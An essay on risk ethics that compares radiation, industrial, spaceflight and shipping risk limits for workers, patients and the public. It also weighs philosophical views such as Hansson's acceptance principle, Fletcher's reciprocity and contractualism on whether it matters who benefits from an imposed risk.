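Volunteers in medical research are one such group. *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, a page in the ICRP's online encyclopedia, ICRPaedia, includes among them people in programmes that bring them no direct benefit. The ICRP's planning limit for volunteers depends on how much the knowledge gained would benefit society: below 0.1 mSv if the benefit is minor, 0.1 to 1 mSv if it is intermediate, 1 to 10 mSv if it is moderate, and more than 10 mSv if it is substantial. The permitted dose can therefore rise more than a hundredfold with no direct benefit to the volunteer. In the highest category, a volunteer may receive over ten times the yearly public limit.

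Rescuers in a radiation emergency may receive higher doses. Informed volunteers who are saving lives face no dose restriction if the benefit to others outweighs their own risk. For other urgent rescue work, the ICRP gives levels of 500 or 1,000 mSv. A strict limit for everyone who bears a risk for other people's sake would forbid such doses, so the ICRP evidently gives free and informed choice great weight, independent of who benefits.

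Infants who need a scan or radiotherapy are in the opposite position, because they benefit but cannot consent. They have no dose limit either. Their parents decide for them, so someone does consent, but the usual public limit does not apply even though the person at risk had no say.

Carers fall in between. Some patients leave hospital with radioactive medicine still in their bodies and expose the people around them. For an adult who looks after such a patient, the ICRP recommends a planning limit of 5 mSv for the whole period of care, and it accepts more for the parents of a very sick child. The public limit of 1 mSv a year still applies to visitors who are not helping with the care and to infants and young children in the patient's home, even though these children may gain as much as any adult from having a parent back. The ICRP notes that children's thyroid glands are more sensitive to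 radiation, and small children also cannot agree to the exposure.

The same happens inside a nuclear plant. Once a worker declares she is pregnant, her employer must keep the additional dose to the foetus to about 1 mSv for the rest of the pregnancy. The ICRP treats the foetus's exposure as that of a member of the public. The child will presumably benefit from its mother's wages, but the higher limit she accepted for herself does not apply to it.

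### Whether workers are paid for the danger

Pay is the most obvious benefit that a radiation worker has and a neighbour lacks. Shrader-Frechette and Persson (2001), in *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection*, examine the argument that higher wages justify higher limits. According to the theory of compensating wage differentials, employers must pay more for a dangerous job than for an otherwise similar safe one, or nobody would take it. Defenders of the higher limit add that workers know and have agreed to the risks.

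With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a worker who received 20 mSv every year would need about $10,000 a year in extra pay to offset the risk (1 in 1,000 × $10 million). Her ordinary wage doesn't count towards this if she could earn the same in a safe job.

Shrader-Frechette and Persson doubt that many workers receive such a premium. They cite American research from the early 1980s that found higher pay for dangerous work among workers who were white, male, young, unionised and college-educated, but no premium for workers without those advantages. Averaging the two groups makes dangerous work appear to pay better for everyone. Shrader-Frechette and Persson also question whether workers consent to the risk. They point out that people with more education and income are less willing to take risky jobs, and that most American uranium miners were Native Americans in places with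 high unemployment, who often had to choose between a dangerous job and no job.

The wage studies are old and cover dangerous work in general, so they don't establish what a reactor technician earns for her exposure today. A miner who would otherwise be unemployed may also gain a great deal from the job, even if it pays no premium for danger. He then passes the person-by-person test because his alternatives are so poor, which makes the test look less reassuring. But the studies do undermine the assumption that a higher limit for workers reflects a benefit to each of them. The limit is the same whether or not a worker is paid extra for the danger.

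### How stable the radiation ratios are

The public radiation limit was a tenth of the worker limit in the 1960s and is now a twentieth. If the gap reflected how much more workers benefit, it should have stayed about the same unless jobs or wages changed, but it has moved for other reasons. In the 1960s, radiation authorities justified the lower public limit without mentioning benefit. They said that the public includes children, that its members have not chosen the exposure, that nobody selects, supervises or monitors them, and that they already face the risks of their own jobs.

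The ratio also varies by part of the body. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives skin limits of 500 mSv a year for workers and 50 mSv for the public, a ratio of 10. The 2007 recommendations had the same ratio for the lens of the eye, with limits of 150 and 15 mSv. The ICRP later cut the workers' eye limit to 20 mSv, after reviewing evidence that the lens is more sensitive than it had thought, and left the public limit at 15. A worker's limit is now 20 times the public's for her whole body, 10 times for her skin and 1.3 times for her eyes, though her wages are the same in each case.

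More changes are possible. The ICRP's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes reviewing and revising the whole system as a central priority that year. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), to which ICRP chair Werner Rühm contributed, examines two of the system's basic questions: which doses people can tolerate, and how far it is reasonable to reduce them. The 2007 figures remain the ICRP's general recommendations while this work continues.

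The United States has a wider gap between its worker and public limits than the ICRP recommends. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows workers 50 mSv a year and the public 1 mSv. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports that the limits would not change, but Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) lists "higher public dose and effluent thresholds" among the changes. The two accounts may be compatible, since the proposal also revises what happens when an operator exceeds the public limit in certain circumstances.

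The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the old rule to telling drivers to stay under 55 miles per hour and also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). He said the reforms were necessary because data centres, artificial intelligence and industry urgently need more electricity. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that companies would lose the incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, notes that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The change could take effect in early 2027.

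The dispute matters when comparing limits because a limit is only the top of the permitted range. If operators must keep pushing doses down, people near a plant may receive a small fraction of 1 mSv. Without that duty, their doses could rise while the official ratio stayed at 50.

### British limits for industry

Radiation limits restrict a dose, while the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, expresses its limits as a yearly probability of death. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the highest tolerable risk at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

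The HSE's phrase combines two reasons for being strict. "Imposed" means that the people at risk did not choose the risk, and "the wider interest of society" means that much of the benefit goes to other people. The HSE does not say how much of the factor of ten is due to each reason. It calls the factor "an order of magnitude", which is a round number rather than a measurement.

These figures are upper limits, and companies must reduce risks below them unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The HSE considers a risk of 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable for both workers and the public, and does not usually ask for further action at that level. Who benefits and who consented therefore affects the British limits only for fairly large risks.

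### Passengers on rockets and people on the ground

American rules for commercial spaceflight separate the two groups more sharply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches, but Congress has barred it until January 2028 from regulating the safety of the people on board, except in response to serious accidents or close calls. The rules set no maximum probability of death for customers, but a company that sells a seat must tell the customer in writing about the known hazards and the vehicle's safety record, state that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and get the customer's signed consent.

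The launch rules that the FAA adopted in 2020 set numerical limits on the risk to people on the ground. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury from a launch, and the expected number of such casualties among the whole public may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. The expected number rises with the number of people in danger, so a rocket that flies over a city must be more reliable than one that flies over the sea.

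The rules also set a separate limit for a middle group, neighbouring operations personnel, who work at the launch site for another operator and have to stay at their posts during the launch. Each may face a 1 in 100,000 risk, ten times the public limit. Their livelihood depends on the spaceport, but they gain little from this launch. A likely reason for the higher limit is that clearing the whole site for every launch would stop everyone else's work.

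There is no official ratio between passengers and the public, because there is no risk limit for passengers. A rough idea comes from NASA, which asked the companies that carry its astronauts to the space station to keep the chance of losing the crew to at most 1 in 270 per mission, about 3,700 times the risk allowed to a bystander. But NASA's astronauts are trained employees, and a tourist might accept more or less danger.

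The FAA's figures apply to each launch, while the British figures apply to a year. At a site with 100 launches a year, the same neighbour could face the maximum risk 100 times, for a total annual risk of 1 in 10,000. That equals the HSE's limit for the public, although the FAA's figure looks a hundred times stricter and covers serious injuries as well as deaths.

### Ships and the value of an activity

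The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, suggests risk limits in its guidelines on *Formal Safety Assessment*, a method for evaluating new safety rules. The highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for crew members and 1 in 10,000 a year for both passengers and people ashore. The targets for new ships are a tenth of these figures.

Ship passengers have the same risk limit as people ashore, and only the crew may face more. If choice and benefit both justify a higher limit, passengers should have one too, because they chose to travel and they benefit from the voyage, whereas people living beside a harbour may have done neither. But crew members are trained for emergencies and spend much more of the year on board. Passengers also have little control over the ship and usually know little about its condition, so their consent may not count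 for much.

For accidents that kill many people at once, the guidelines refer to a method that Norway proposed in 2000, which ties the permitted number of deaths to the economic value of the activity. The analyst takes a benchmark of deaths per dollar from elsewhere in the economy. For crew, the benchmark is deaths at work divided by national income, and for passengers it comes from another form of transport, such as airlines. The analyst then multiplies the benchmark by the economic value of a type of ship to get the expected number of deaths a year that the method treats as acceptable.

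Suppose that a ship earns $20 million a year and the benchmark is one death per $1 billion (both figures are inventions). The acceptable average is then 0.02 deaths a year. The next step spreads this total over small and large accidents. The method assumes that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number killed, so accidents with at least 100 deaths may happen a hundredth as often as accidents with at least one. If F is the permitted yearly frequency of accidents with at least one death, and the ship carries 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is

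F × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000) = F × 7.49.

Setting this equal to 0.02 gives an F of about 0.0027, or one fatal accident in 370 years. An accident that kills at least 100 people may happen once in 37,000 years. The method then sets an upper limit ten times higher, or one such accident in 3,700 years, and a lower limit at a tenth of the average, below which the risk is negligible.

Under this method, the number of deaths allowed doubles when a ship's revenue doubles. The calculation uses the total value of the activity, regardless of who receives it, so a rise in the owner's profits loosens the limit for the deckhands even if their wages stay the same. The average test also ignores who benefits, but this method is much stricter. It allows one death per $1 billion of revenue, whereas the average test would break even at 100 if revenue counted as benefit and the VSL were $10 million. The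 separate limits for each crew member, passenger and person ashore still apply, and they do not rise with revenue.

### The ratios side by side

The table divides the limit for each group by the limit for the general public in the same field.

| Field | Group | Limit for the group | Limit for the public | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation (ICRP) | Patients | None | 1 mSv a year | No ratio |
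| Radiation (ICRP) | Workers, whole body | 20 mSv a year on average | 1 mSv a year | 20 |
| Radiation (ICRP) | Workers, lens of the eye | 20 mSv a year on average | 15 mSv a year | 1.3 |
| Radiation (ICRP) | Adult carers | 5 mSv per period of care | 1 mSv a year | About 5 |
| Radiation (ICRP) | Research volunteers, substantial benefit to society | More than 10 mSv | 1 mSv a year | More than 10 |
| Radiation (United States) | Workers | 50 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year | 50 |
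| British industry (HSE) | Workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 |
| Spaceflight (FAA) | Passengers | None | 1 in a million per launch | No ratio |
| Spaceflight (FAA) | Other operators' staff at the site | 1 in 100,000 per launch | 1 in a million per launch | 10 |
| Shipping (IMO) | Crew | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 |
| Shipping (IMO) | Passengers | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 |

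The public never has the looser limit, and workers' limits are usually 10 to 50 times the public's. This consistency is weaker evidence than it appears, because the limits were not all set independently. The IMO's guidelines for shipping draw on the HSE's figures for British industry, and the HSE developed its approach partly for nuclear power, where it had the ICRP's limits to consider.

### What accident records and surveys add

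In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out what risks society accepts in practice, rather than what limits regulators set. He compared activities such as hunting, skiing, smoking, flying and the use of electric power, measuring risk as deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of activities people choose by how much the average participant spends on them, and the benefit of activities whose risks people do not choose by how much they add to the average person's income.

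Starr concluded that accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit goes with eight times the risk. He also concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. If these results are right, they give separate estimates of how benefit and choice affect accepted risk, which the official limits do not.

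Starr's results are not reliable enough to set risk limits. He compared only a handful of activities, and Otway and Cohen (1975) reworked his data and found that the results depended heavily on how the figures were handled. Money spent on skiing and income gained from electricity are also different kinds of benefit, so a gap between voluntary and involuntary activities may come partly from the way he measured them. A death rate also shows only the risk people put up with, whether or not they knew about it or agreed to it. Many smokers in the 1960s did not know how dangerous smoking was, and people who lived near power stations had often had no chance to object.

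In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, surgery, handguns and bicycles. Participants rated each activity's risks and benefits, and said how much safer it would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They also rated nine features of each risk, including whether people face it voluntarily, can control it, know about it and dread it.

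The ratings showed little relation between the current risks of the 30 activities and their benefits, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance. Participants thought most of the current risks were too high. When the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants called acceptable, the adjusted risks tended to rise with benefit. For a given benefit, participants also tolerated more risk from activities that were voluntary, familiar or controllable.

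The sample was small and unrepresentative. More importantly for this question, participants rated the overall benefits of each activity, not the benefits to the people it endangers. Someone could rate nuclear power as highly beneficial while believing that people who live near the plants gain almost nothing. The survey therefore supports the claim that people accept more risk for more benefit, but it does not show whether they care who benefits. Starr's figures for involuntary risks have the same limitation, because the average person's income does not show how the gains are divided.

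### Why no ratio isolates benefit

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed the risk limits then in use and found no fixed level that was acceptable in every case. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) quotes the agency's list of factors that may matter, including the severity, certainty and reversibility of the harm, how familiar the risk is, whether people accept it voluntarily, whether they are compensated, how useful the activity is, and what the alternatives are. Several of these factors usually differ between workers and neighbours.

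A nuclear worker earns a wage and, at least formally, chose the job. She is an adult, while the neighbours include infants. She is trained, wears a device that measures her dose and can move to other duties if the reading is too high. The size of each group also matters. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 means one expected death a year among 1,000 workers but 1,000 among a million neighbours, so a regulator concerned only with total deaths would have a reason to be stricter with the public. A limit of 1 mSv for everyone inside a reactor building might also make some maintenance impossible.

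The ICRP's limit for workers is 20 times its limit for the public, but we can't tell from the limits how much of that ratio comes from the worker's benefit. For illustration, it could be the product of a factor of 2 for benefit, 5 for choosing the job and 2 for monitoring, or equally of 5 for benefit, 2 for choice and 2 for monitoring. Comparing more industries doesn't help separate these factors if workers in all of them are paid, trained adults who chose their jobs.

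Fischhoff gives the example of a rule that limits the risk of death to 1 in a million for anyone who lives at the edge of a plant for 70 years. The same limit applies to a middle-aged employee who moved there for the cheap housing and short walk to work, and to a child whose parents could not afford to leave when the plant arrived. The employee chose to live there and benefits from the plant, while the child may have had no choice and get no benefit. To know how much those differences should matter, a regulator would have to look at each person's balance of risk and benefit, which a single limit for everyone leaves out.

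If pay, choice, age, monitoring and cost all push towards a higher limit for workers, then none of them alone can account for more than the whole ratio between the worker and public limits. A worker's personal benefit would then raise the ICRP's whole-body limit by at most a factor of 20, and probably by much less. This bound applies only to a benefit about as large as a job. Radiation can save a patient's life, and the ICRP removed the limit for patients.

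## Why should it matter morally who gets the benefit?

We can't learn from official limits how much it should matter who benefits, so we need a moral argument. Many economists and some philosophers would say it shouldn't matter at all and use the average test.

### The case for counting only totals

The average test treats people alike in one sense, because a death or a dollar counts the same no matter who suffers or gains it. A regulator who blocks the chemical plant spares the neighbour an expected loss of $800 and costs the owner $4,800. Anyone who supports the regulator has to explain why the neighbour's smaller loss should outweigh the owner's larger one.

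Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, criticises the practice of choosing the option with the lowest expected harm, but sets out the usual argument for it. If a region can expect 400 road deaths a year with optional seat belts and 300 with compulsory ones, making them compulsory will save about 100 lives a year, because chance variations average out over so many accidents. Regulators who choose the lowest expected harm in every decision about car safety can therefore be fairly sure of keeping the total down.

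A related argument applies to individuals, who may lose from one project and gain from the next. If the plant's neighbour is an owner in some other town, he loses $800 here, gains $4,800 there and ends up $4,000 ahead. In a society where these roles keep changing, even selfish people would want regulators to use the average test. But the argument depends on the roles changing, because the law of large numbers makes the total predictable without redistributing the losses. If ten such plants go up beside the same poor district, each resident is $8,000 worse off and the owners collect $48,000 for each resident exposed.

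In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that doesn't depend on the long run, which Bovens explains in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*. Harsanyi set out minimal conditions of rationality for ranking risky options and proved that anyone who meets them must rank the options by a weighted average of each person's expected well-being. If the ranking also doesn't depend on who is who, everyone gets the same weight.

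Bovens gives an example with two people, here called Ann and Ben. One option has a 30 percent chance of giving Ann 20 units of well-being and Ben 2, and a 70 percent chance of giving Ann 1 and Ben 4. The other gives each 5 for certain. The gamble's expected value is 6.7 for Ann and 3.4 for Ben, an average of 5.05, so Harsanyi's result favours the gamble. Bovens thinks many decision-makers would choose 5 each. They might dislike Ben's poorer prospects, the likelihood of a bad result overall, the inequality in either outcome, or gambling with someone else's welfare. Under Harsanyi's conditions, none of these reasons can change the ranking.

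Defenders of the average test can also attack the alternatives. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many of the rival principles also amount to adding up gains and losses across people. She says the rest work only for unusual cases at the margins of social life, and would forbid all action if we applied them to everyday conduct.

Adding up risks across people can justify putting a very large risk on one of them. In an example of Hansson's, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so by the average test the manager should send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse,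 out of fairness to the repairman. That may be right, but refusing adds about nine expected deaths, and the people nearby did not agree to the danger either.

### Hansson's acceptance principle

Hansson begins with the individual instead of the total. Everyone, he says, has a right not to have others expose them to risk, though other considerations can override it. He then looks for the conditions under which they do, and arrives at his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules:

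1. The risk must pass the average test. Hansson rejects this because it lets some people endanger others for their own gain.
2. The risk must pass the person-by-person test. This would stop all car traffic.
3. Alternatively, several people may share the same risk under an arrangement that benefits the person at risk, as drivers do.
4. The exposure must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. People can now exchange different risks. The factory near my home makes something I don't use, while a distant factory makes something I do use, and one of its neighbours buys the products of mine.
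5. The system must also be equitable.

Hansson adds the last condition to address the example of a society with two classes. The upper class lives in safety, while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The fourth rule permits this arrangement because everyone gains something. Hansson argues that people who bear risks are entitled to a fair share of the advantages, not just some advantage.

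This makes his principle stricter than the person-by-person test in one way. If the plant's neighbour received $1,001 for an expected harm of $1,000, the plant would pass that test, but the neighbour could still complain about the owner's share. The principle is looser in another way, because gains from other activities can make up for a loss from one.

Hansson's principle also changes what a developer has to prove. The average test only requires showing that the risk is acceptable as such, while his principle requires showing why it is acceptable to expose a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, to that risk.

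Driving satisfies Hansson's principle for almost everyone, including people who never drive but rely on buses, deliveries and ambulances. A factory beside a poor district could pass if the district's residents hold good jobs there, or if other districts bear comparable dangers for their benefit. The factory fails if the district bears the danger while the profits go to other people. Hansson calls the principle preliminary and does not say how large a share is fair, so it can rule out some arrangements but can't by itself produce a risk limit.

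### Reciprocal risks

The American legal scholar George Fletcher asks in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) when accident law should make people pay for injuries they cause. His premise is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People who endanger each other to about the same degree remain equally secure, so each must accept the danger. Someone who imposes a much greater risk than he receives takes more than his share of security. If that risk leads to an injury, the victim has a right to compensation, though the injurer may have an excuse, such as acting under threat or being unable to know of the danger.

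Two aircraft in the same airspace impose reciprocal risks. An aircraft flying over a house imposes a non-reciprocal risk, because the people in the house pose no comparable danger to it. Neighbours' pets, children and visiting friends create small dangers that roughly cancel out, but someone who brings an unruly horse into the city imposes more risk on his neighbours than they impose on him. In a later comment, Fletcher (1986) described the reciprocity principle as Kantian and the rival approach, which weighs costs against benefits, as utilitarian.

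Fletcher compares risks only with other risks, so it doesn't matter who benefits. On his view, a woman who lives under a flight path and flies every week has the same claim as a neighbour who has never flown. If reciprocity were all that mattered, a mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk would be no reason to tighten a limit.

One of Fletcher's examples suggests that he leaves out something important. In 1910 a Minnesota court considered a ship that had stayed tied to a dock through a two-day storm. The court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably, since leaving would have been foolhardy. But the ship did $500 of damage to the dock, and the court made the shipowner pay because the captain had deliberately used the dock owner's property to save the ship. Fletcher reinterprets the case as one of non-reciprocal risk. The court's reasoning, that one side had protected itself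 at the other's expense, seems a more natural explanation.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the reciprocity principle because he finds no compelling moral basis for it. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the activity's benefits are distributed. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, also wants accident law to attend more to dividing both the burdens and the benefits of risky activities fairly. With that addition, the position comes close to Hansson's.

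Ordinary drivers impose similar risks on one another, but a lorry driver endangers a child on a bicycle far more than the child endangers the driver. Likewise, a factory imposes risks on the residents of a poor district, who impose no comparable risk on it. Fletcher would still not close the factory, because he accepts that society may often need to distribute risks unevenly and says that a violation of equal security does not justify a ban. His argument therefore supports a duty to pay compensation after an accident but does not limit how likely the accident may be.

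### What each person could accept

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes its two main rules. First, only the reasons of single individuals count, so small complaints from many people never add up to a large one. Second, nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. It would be wrong, for example, to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because no single person's discomfort compares with his death.

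When an activity imposes risks, contractualists have to decide when to measure each person's complaint. Endörfer discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and get nothing from air travel. Each has a 1 in a million chance, over a lifetime, of severe injury from falling debris. If we measure complaints before anyone knows the outcome (ex ante), each person's complaint is a severe injury discounted to a millionth of its weight. A ban on flying would certainly deprive passengers of its benefits, which is worse, so air travel is permissible. If we measure complaints by how things will turn out (ex post), the complaint of any one of the about ten people who will be severely injured outweighs a passenger's lost journeys, so air travel is wrong, at least without compensation.

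Rüger (2018) reports in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Scanlon first held the ex post view and later gave it up, crediting the philosopher Johann Frick. Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), and Rüger reconstructs his main argument, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health is worth 10 units, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the expected values are 8 and 9.99. The riskier vaccine is better for every child in advance, even though about 1,000 of them will die. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they chose what was best for their child.

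This is a good argument, but it depends on each child being both the risk bearer and the beneficiary. Doctors who cared about only one of the children would still choose the riskier vaccine. But someone who cared only about a farmer under a flight path would not choose to allow the flights if he gets nothing from them. Endörfer notes that such a case cannot be split into a separate gamble for each person, the way Frick splits the vaccine case. Frick's argument therefore supports the person-by-person test, but the ex ante view also permits risks that fail that test.

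In the chemical plant case, the ex ante view makes the same danger to the neighbour easier to justify when fewer people share the gains, which is the opposite of what a concern about mismatch would suggest. Banning the plant costs the owner $4,800, and allowing it costs the neighbour an expected $800, so the owner has the stronger complaint and the plant may go ahead. If 48 shareholders split the $4,800 equally, a ban would cost each of them only $100, and the neighbour would have the stronger complaint. A contractualist can reply that dollars are a poor measure of complaints, because another $4,800 may change little in a rich man's life. The result then depends on how well off each person is, as well as on who benefits.

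Rüger objects to the ex ante view for a different reason. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either at one box with weak glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose stronger glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages. Life after disfigurement is worth 9.5 on a scale of 10. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view favors shooting at the weak box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, on which only objective chance, not ignorance, reduces a complaint. It is already settled who is in the weak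 box, so her complaint would keep its full weight.

People also differ in their attitudes to risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another (2022)* compares a treatment that is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years with one that has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18 years. The expected loss from the second is only 1.8 years, but many decision theorists think a reasonable person could choose either. If a regulator has to respect every exposed person's attitude, the most cautious resident can block a plant that her neighbours would accept. The article mentions a proposal to use the population's average attitude instead. This would make decisions possible, but it would expose cautious people to more risk than they would accept for the same benefit.

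### Extra weight for the worse off

On the priority view, a gain or loss matters more the worse off the recipient is. Other philosophers care about how evenly risks or outcomes are spread. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, and Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, have worked on formal ways to include distribution when evaluating policies.

Bovens uses a formula that can express such concerns. It replaces the average with the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. Suppose that one person's expected well-being is 16 and another's is 4. The average is 10. With a moderate concern about the gap, the formula gives

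(½ × √16 + ½ × √4)² = 9.

The same formula lowers the value of Ann and Ben's gamble from 5.05 to 4.91, so the certain 5 each becomes the better option.

Suppose the plant's owner is 16 times as well off as the neighbour. Under the same square-root weights, a dollar for the owner counts a quarter as much as a dollar for the neighbour, so his $4,800 counts as $1,200. That still exceeds the neighbour's $800, and the plant goes ahead. If we give the poor more priority, by making a dollar's weight inversely proportional to how well off its recipient is, the owner's gain counts as $300 and the plant does not go ahead. The verdict depends on how much priority the poor deserve, which no measurement can settle.

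The priority view often leads to the same conclusion as a concern about mismatch when a factory stands beside a poor district. But the reason is that the residents are poor, so the view would still protect them if they received much of the benefit. If a struggling family runs a workshop beside a rich man's house, the priority view allows a higher risk to the rich man than the average test does, even if he gains nothing. The view gives a reason to worry about heavy traffic through poor districts, but not to stop people driving.

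*Toward a Responsibility‑Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* (Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom, 2018) argues that a version of the priority view that considers people's own responsibility can meet many plausible demands on how society manages risk. A mountaineer who gets hurt would presumably have a weaker claim to extra weight than a resident who had no choice about the factory.

People seem to care about spreading benefits evenly. Bovens reports a survey that compared a cheap drug for everyone with a more effective drug that the budget would cover for only half the population. The more effective drug would save more lives in total, and decision theorists tended to prefer it, while prospective jurors and medical ethicists tended to prefer the cheap drug for everyone. A lottery would decide who received the better drug, so everyone started with the same chance, but many respondents still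 disliked the unequal odds after the draw.

### Would a right against risk forbid ordinary life?

The main objection to these alternatives is that a right against risk would paralyse society. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive. Hansson shows that requiring everyone's actual consent would also paralyse society, because you could veto my car and I could veto the coal fire that heats your house.

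*Risk Ethics* observes that most people would condemn driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but accept it at 1 in a billion. The right could therefore be limited to risks above some probability, but nobody has found a credible way to derive the cut-off from a theory of rights. A theory on which even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights has no lower limit for harm, so it is hard to see how it could supply one for probability. A fixed cut-off would also ignore benefits, so it would treat an ambulance and a street race alike if they imposed the same risk.

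*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines this repair and another, which lets people infringe the right if they pay compensation. It finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the cut-off.

Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a limited right to do things that endanger others. A general ban on some risks would restrict freedom too much. Other risks would do too much damage to people's well-being if they were generally permitted, and anyone who imposes them needs a sufficient reason. Ordinary driving is presumably an example of the first kind of risk, and running a chemical plant an example of the second.

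Hansson replies that we should judge systems instead of single acts, as his later rules do. This also answers part of Fried's challenge. Hansson adds up each person's gains and losses across many activities, but he does not let one person's gain cancel another's loss.

The reply works for driving, but whether it works for other activities depends largely on what we compare. Nearly everyone is better off in an industrial society than outside society, so almost any factory would pass on that comparison. Hardly any car journey would pass if the alternative were the same society without that one journey. A more useful comparison is between a society in which everyone may do something and one in which nobody may. Most people gain from a general permission to drive. A general permission to build chemical plants beside houses is harder to defend to people who will never own one, unless cheaper products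 or local jobs make up for it. If only a handful of companies could ever use the permission, everyone else has nothing to exchange and must benefit in some other way.

Even then, a few people could block something very valuable. A hospital that saves hundreds of lives fails the person-by-person test if it leaves one resident a dollar worse off. Hansson can point to everything else the resident gains from living in a society that builds hospitals. But those gains may not outweigh the losses of a resident who has had bad luck all his life, and in his case the average test looks more humane than the alternatives.

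### When the danger falls on everyone

Imagine a town of 1,000 people with a machine that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them all in a single accident. It brings each resident $200, and its owner, who also lives there, gets another $4.8 million. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, the expected harm is $1,000 per resident, or $1 million in total. The gains total $5 million, but almost all of that goes to the owner, who bears the same risk as everyone else.

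| View | Verdict on the machine | Effect of the owner's own exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Average test | Accept, since $5 million exceeds $1 million | Adds $1,000 to the expected harm |
| Hansson | Reject, unless the wider system gives the other residents a fair share | None for the other residents |
| Fletcher | No ban, but the owner owes compensation for injuries | None, because endangering yourself does not make a risk reciprocal |
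| Contractualism, ex ante | Accept if money measures complaints, since a ban costs the owner far more than the $800 each other resident loses | Makes his complaint against a ban $1,000 smaller |
| Contractualism, ex post | Unclear | Gives him a complaint of his own if the accident happens |
| Priority to the worse off | Depends on how rich the owner is and how strong the priority is | Slightly lowers the value of the whole arrangement |

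Under each of these views, the owner's own exposure to the risk does little to justify the danger to anyone else. The owner's exposure matters much more if the other residents also have a large share in the profits or run equally dangerous machines of their own.

Fletcher's remedy is useless if the accident happens, because the accident would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. How ex post contractualists would judge the risk is unclear. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. When ten million people each face a separate 1 in a million chance of injury, someone almost certainly gets hurt, and that person's complaint counts in full. If instead a single accident has a 1 in a million chance of injuring all ten million, the expected number of injuries is still ten, but most likely nobody gets hurt. Ex post contractualists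 might then discount the complaint, though they disagree about how. Their view, which critics consider far too strict about air travel, could therefore be lenient about a catastrophe.

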